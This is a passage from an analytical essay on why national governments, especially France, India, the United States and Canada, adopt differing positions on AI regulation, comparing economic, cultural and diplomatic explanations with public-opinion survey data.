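The French government took up the case. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Negotiators agreed on the Act anyway, and a few days later Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it would no longer produce or invent. He compared France with Britain, which had no such law, and said that both were far behind the Americans and the Chinese. An Indian minister could have made the same argument about India.

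Distance from the frontier fits this episode better than any other. Mistral was small but on course to cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and two of its models later did. Most EU countries had no developer near the threshold and were content with the rule. South Korea later set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which none of its companies was about to reach.

Later events made the argument look more self-interested. In February 2024, weeks after France had dropped its resistance, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Several members of the European Parliament felt that Mistral had lobbied them in the name of European independence while negotiating with an American giant. The episode shows how easily a firm can present its own interest as Europe's, but Mensch's argument could still be right, since the costs of compliance and computing may be why a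 small company needs a large partner.

Mistral has since accepted more rules than it once said it could accept. In July 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though that month it also joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. In November 2026 it signed Macron's Paris Call for AI safety, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the text was too weak.

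Macron's language has changed too. After meeting around 50 leaders, executives and researchers, he said AI carried real risks for collective security and named three priorities: independent public evaluation of the most advanced models, quicker sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by calling for AI that is safe and secure but also "widely available to all".

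France is still behind the United States and China, so its economic position can't account for the change of tone. A year of accidents at American laboratories probably does. Its position may account for the form of the commitments, though. France stayed off the list of leaders who called for mandatory testing, then hosted a voluntary agreement that its national champion could sign without much expense. The signatories do want governments to develop legal frameworks that give AI companies certainty and protect citizens if something causes damage on a large scale, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

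That article gives another small piece of evidence against the cultural explanation. In June 2026 Canada launched its own national AI strategy, called "AI for All". Prime Minister Mark Carney said, as strongly as Jaishankar might have, that his country wasn't waiting for people it didn't know or trust to decide AI's future elsewhere. His government is putting $1.6 billion into the Canadian developer Cohere.

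Other Europeans also worry about dependence. Two days after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, the European AI Forum, an industry group, wrote in *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) that Europe relied on American providers and that this was "not fine". Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) say mid-sized economies must choose between depending on whoever controls foreign models and limiting their use of AI, which risks leaving them behind for good. The researchers propose pooling resources, while many Indians who reason the same way would rather build at home.

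### American critics of the leaders

The argument has also been common in the United States, which has the most incumbents. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. At about the same time Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would protect their own companies.

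Neither man was speaking for a poor country, but Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and Meta was trailing OpenAI and giving its models away. Both were on the side of people who would have to catch up with the leaders, or who would gain if the leaders' product became free. So a person's place in the industry best predicted whether they made the argument in 2023, and nationality hardly mattered.

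Ng and LeCun have been more consistent than Macron. In the summer of 2025, Ng supported a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. In November 2025, LeCun was leaving Meta to start his own company when he dismissed Anthropic's report of an AI-run hacking campaign as an attempt to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. He kept his view even though he was about to change employers, which suggests that he believes it. The economic explanation is more useful for predicting which arguments an industry will adopt than for judging what any one person believes.

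### What the public thinks

If governments were acting on culture, opinion surveys should reflect it. In the spring of 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked about 23,700 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos warns that its samples in many developing countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and those are the people most likely to gain from AI.

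A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG found a similar split a few months later. Among more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of those in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

It's tempting to conclude that poorer, faster-growing countries like AI because technology has recently made their lives better. But most of the enthusiastic countries are in Asia and most of the wary ones are in Europe and North America, so income may be standing in for region. A researcher could try to separate the two with a regression such as

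optimism = a(region) + b × ln(income) + g × growth + error

where a(region) gives each region its own average. The coefficients b and g then show whether richer or faster-growing countries are more optimistic than others in the same region. With 32 countries in half a dozen regions, each comparison rests on about five countries, so one unusual country can change the answer.

Several countries fit poorly with an economic explanation. Thailand has grown more slowly than most of its neighbours for years, but Thais were nearly as positive about AI as Indonesians. Japan and South Korea have similar incomes, but Ipsos has repeatedly found South Koreans much keener on AI. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, but so were nearly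 half of Brazilians, whose incomes are far lower. The share was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, although South Koreans are several times richer than Brazilians.

Income therefore correlates with optimism worldwide, but within a region neither income nor growth seems to predict it reliably. Culture, or at least something that neighbouring countries share, may explain some of the difference. This could be recent experience rather than an ancient tradition. South Koreans have watched electronics make their country rich, for example, while Americans have had a decade of bad news about social media. The evidence on attitudes to robots is also more mixed than Ito's essay suggests. When Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared these attitudes across several countries in 2007, the Americans were the most positive and the Japanese were not especially positive.

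None of these surveys asked about frontier models, caps or export controls. A person can like her translation app and also want the next model tested for its ability to design a virus.

Public opinion is a poor guide to policy. Canadians and Americans gave almost the same answers to Ipsos, and the two countries are about as close culturally as any two large neighbours. But Carney signed an appeal for mandatory testing, while Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would accept no global governance. American voters weren't demanding that refusal. In a 2025 Gallup survey of just over 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

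In India, 89% of Pew's respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, the highest share among the 25 countries surveyed. A public with that much trust will probably accept either strict or loose rules, so Indian opinion can't explain why the government changed its approach in the autumn.

### Five weeks in India

Between 21 September and 23 October, India's IT ministry went from seeing no reason to slow AI work to promising a law. India's culture, income, distance from the frontier and memory of embargoes didn't change in those 32 days, so four of the five explanations can't account for the timing.

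Officials gave new information as the reason for the change. At the launch of the World Bank's AI report on 8 October, IT secretary S. Krishnan said that times had changed since the Bank wrote it and that "existential risks are laid out far more explicitly", according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. He noted that the Bank's advice, to rely on existing laws first, resembled India's earlier proposal, so he was also distancing himself a little from his ministry's former position.

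The government never offered to limit the training of Indian models, either before or after its change of mind, which fits an economic motive. On the day he promised the consultation paper, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also announced a tender for another 10,000 GPUs. Aryan reports in *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* that the state will guarantee use of the chips for up to five years, so that suppliers needn't worry about idle machines. The government was preparing to regulate AI products while paying for more capacity to train them.

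Indian companies made the same distinction. On 4 October PTI reported that Srikanth Velamakanni, the chairman of Nasscom, wanted India to write its own safety accord, with stricter rules as AI systems become more powerful and autonomous. Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the voice-AI company Gnani.ai, wanted foreign companies to face the same rules as Indian ones because they compete for the same customers. Both asked for regulation on terms that wouldn't put Indian firms at a disadvantage.

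Diplomatic advantage is the only other explanation that could fit the timing. In September, according to Outlook India, Jaishankar urged developing countries to ensure that "our concerns do not get deprioritised" and offered to share tools developed in India. By late October, with governments in Europe and North America calling for oversight, Vaishnaw was presenting India as one of the top AI ecosystems and saying that any initiative "has to be globally aligned" (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*). A country that wants to help write the rules can't easily keep saying it doesn't need any. Krishnan's explanation is simpler and probably explains more, but the two are compatible.

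### Where the economic explanation struggles

The United States is the hardest case for an economic explanation, though its position still fits its commercial interests. It has the most to lose if others catch up, so on a crude economic reading it should welcome rules that freeze its lead, but it rejects them in the name of the countries behind it. However, a frontier pause or a testing duty would fall mainly on American companies, and a pause would let others close the gap. Washington has been much more willing to use chip controls, which fall on everyone else. China likewise opposes the controls that hurt it and favours the open models it exports.

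Rescuing the theory this way makes it less informative. If leaders and latecomers both resist whatever harms them most, being a latecomer adds nothing to the explanation, and "economic position" comes close to meaning "interest". The theory still rules some things out, and would be hard to defend if Washington offered to halt its own laboratories while freeing chip sales to China, or if India volunteered for a universal cap without asking for anything in return.

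The need to catch up can't explain why American policy changed, and culture probably can't either. In October 2023 the Biden administration made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. By September 2026 Donald Trump was calling AI risk a "hoax". The United States led the field in both years, and its culture was presumably much the same. The party in power made the difference, as it probably does in Argentina. Milei opposes nearly all regulation, but his successor may not. Argentina also hopes to attract foreign data centres, so it has an economic reason to resist the rules as well as an ideological one. None of the five explanations in the table covers ideology, so it should be added.

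The cases are few and aren't a random sample. Jahangir and Hendrix quote eleven of the 128 governments that raised AI, and journalists prefer striking lines. The distances are also bunched together. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. That leaves around 5% for all other countries, so distance can't explain much of the difference between India, Nigeria and Barbados.

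Official arguments may be pretexts, as some Europeans suspected after Mistral's partnership with Microsoft. One way to find out is to meet the stated objection and see whether the resistance ends. India dropped its objection to the ozone treaty once funding was provided, which suggests the objection was sincere. Nobody has made a comparable offer on AI. If India refused a frontier-only pause that came with guaranteed computing power and a vote on the thresholds, its stated concern about access would look like a pretext.

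Economic and cultural causes can also be hard to separate, because one produces the other. Gerschenkron observed that late industrialisers needed an inspiring ideology as well as bank finance. French financiers had Saint-Simon's socialism, Germans had List's nationalism, and Russians in the 1890s had Marxism. Technological self-reliance plays a similar role in India. The idea took hold because other countries refused to supply India with fuel, computers and rocket engines, and schools, films and ministers' speeches now pass it on to people who have never needed an export licence. A defender of the cultural explanation could therefore fairly call this inherited attitude cultural.

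### How much the economic explanation explains

The economic explanation is best at predicting which rules a government will object to. Latecomers have mostly complained about chip controls, withdrawn models and rules made without them, and a good number have supported testing requirements that would bind other countries' companies. France resisted a threshold when a French company was about to cross it. The explanation shouldn't be expected to be more precise than that, since Kenya and Nigeria had much the same interests but expressed opposite attitudes within a week.

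Culture seems to explain government policy poorly. Canada disagreed with the United States, India with Pakistan, and Türkiye with Argentina, despite their cultural similarities, while governments with very little in common signed the same texts. Culture is a better explanation of public opinion, where region seems to matter at least as much as income. Memory of denial mostly affects what governments emphasize. It helps explain why Indian ministers return so often to access and equal status, and it would probably make them reject an unequal rule even if the rule placed little burden on India.

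The next test may come from Sarvam, whose trillion-parameter model could cross the EU's threshold in 2027. India would then be roughly where France was in 2023. If economic position and distance matter as much as they seem to, the Indian government will start to complain about a European rule it has so far had little reason to mention.
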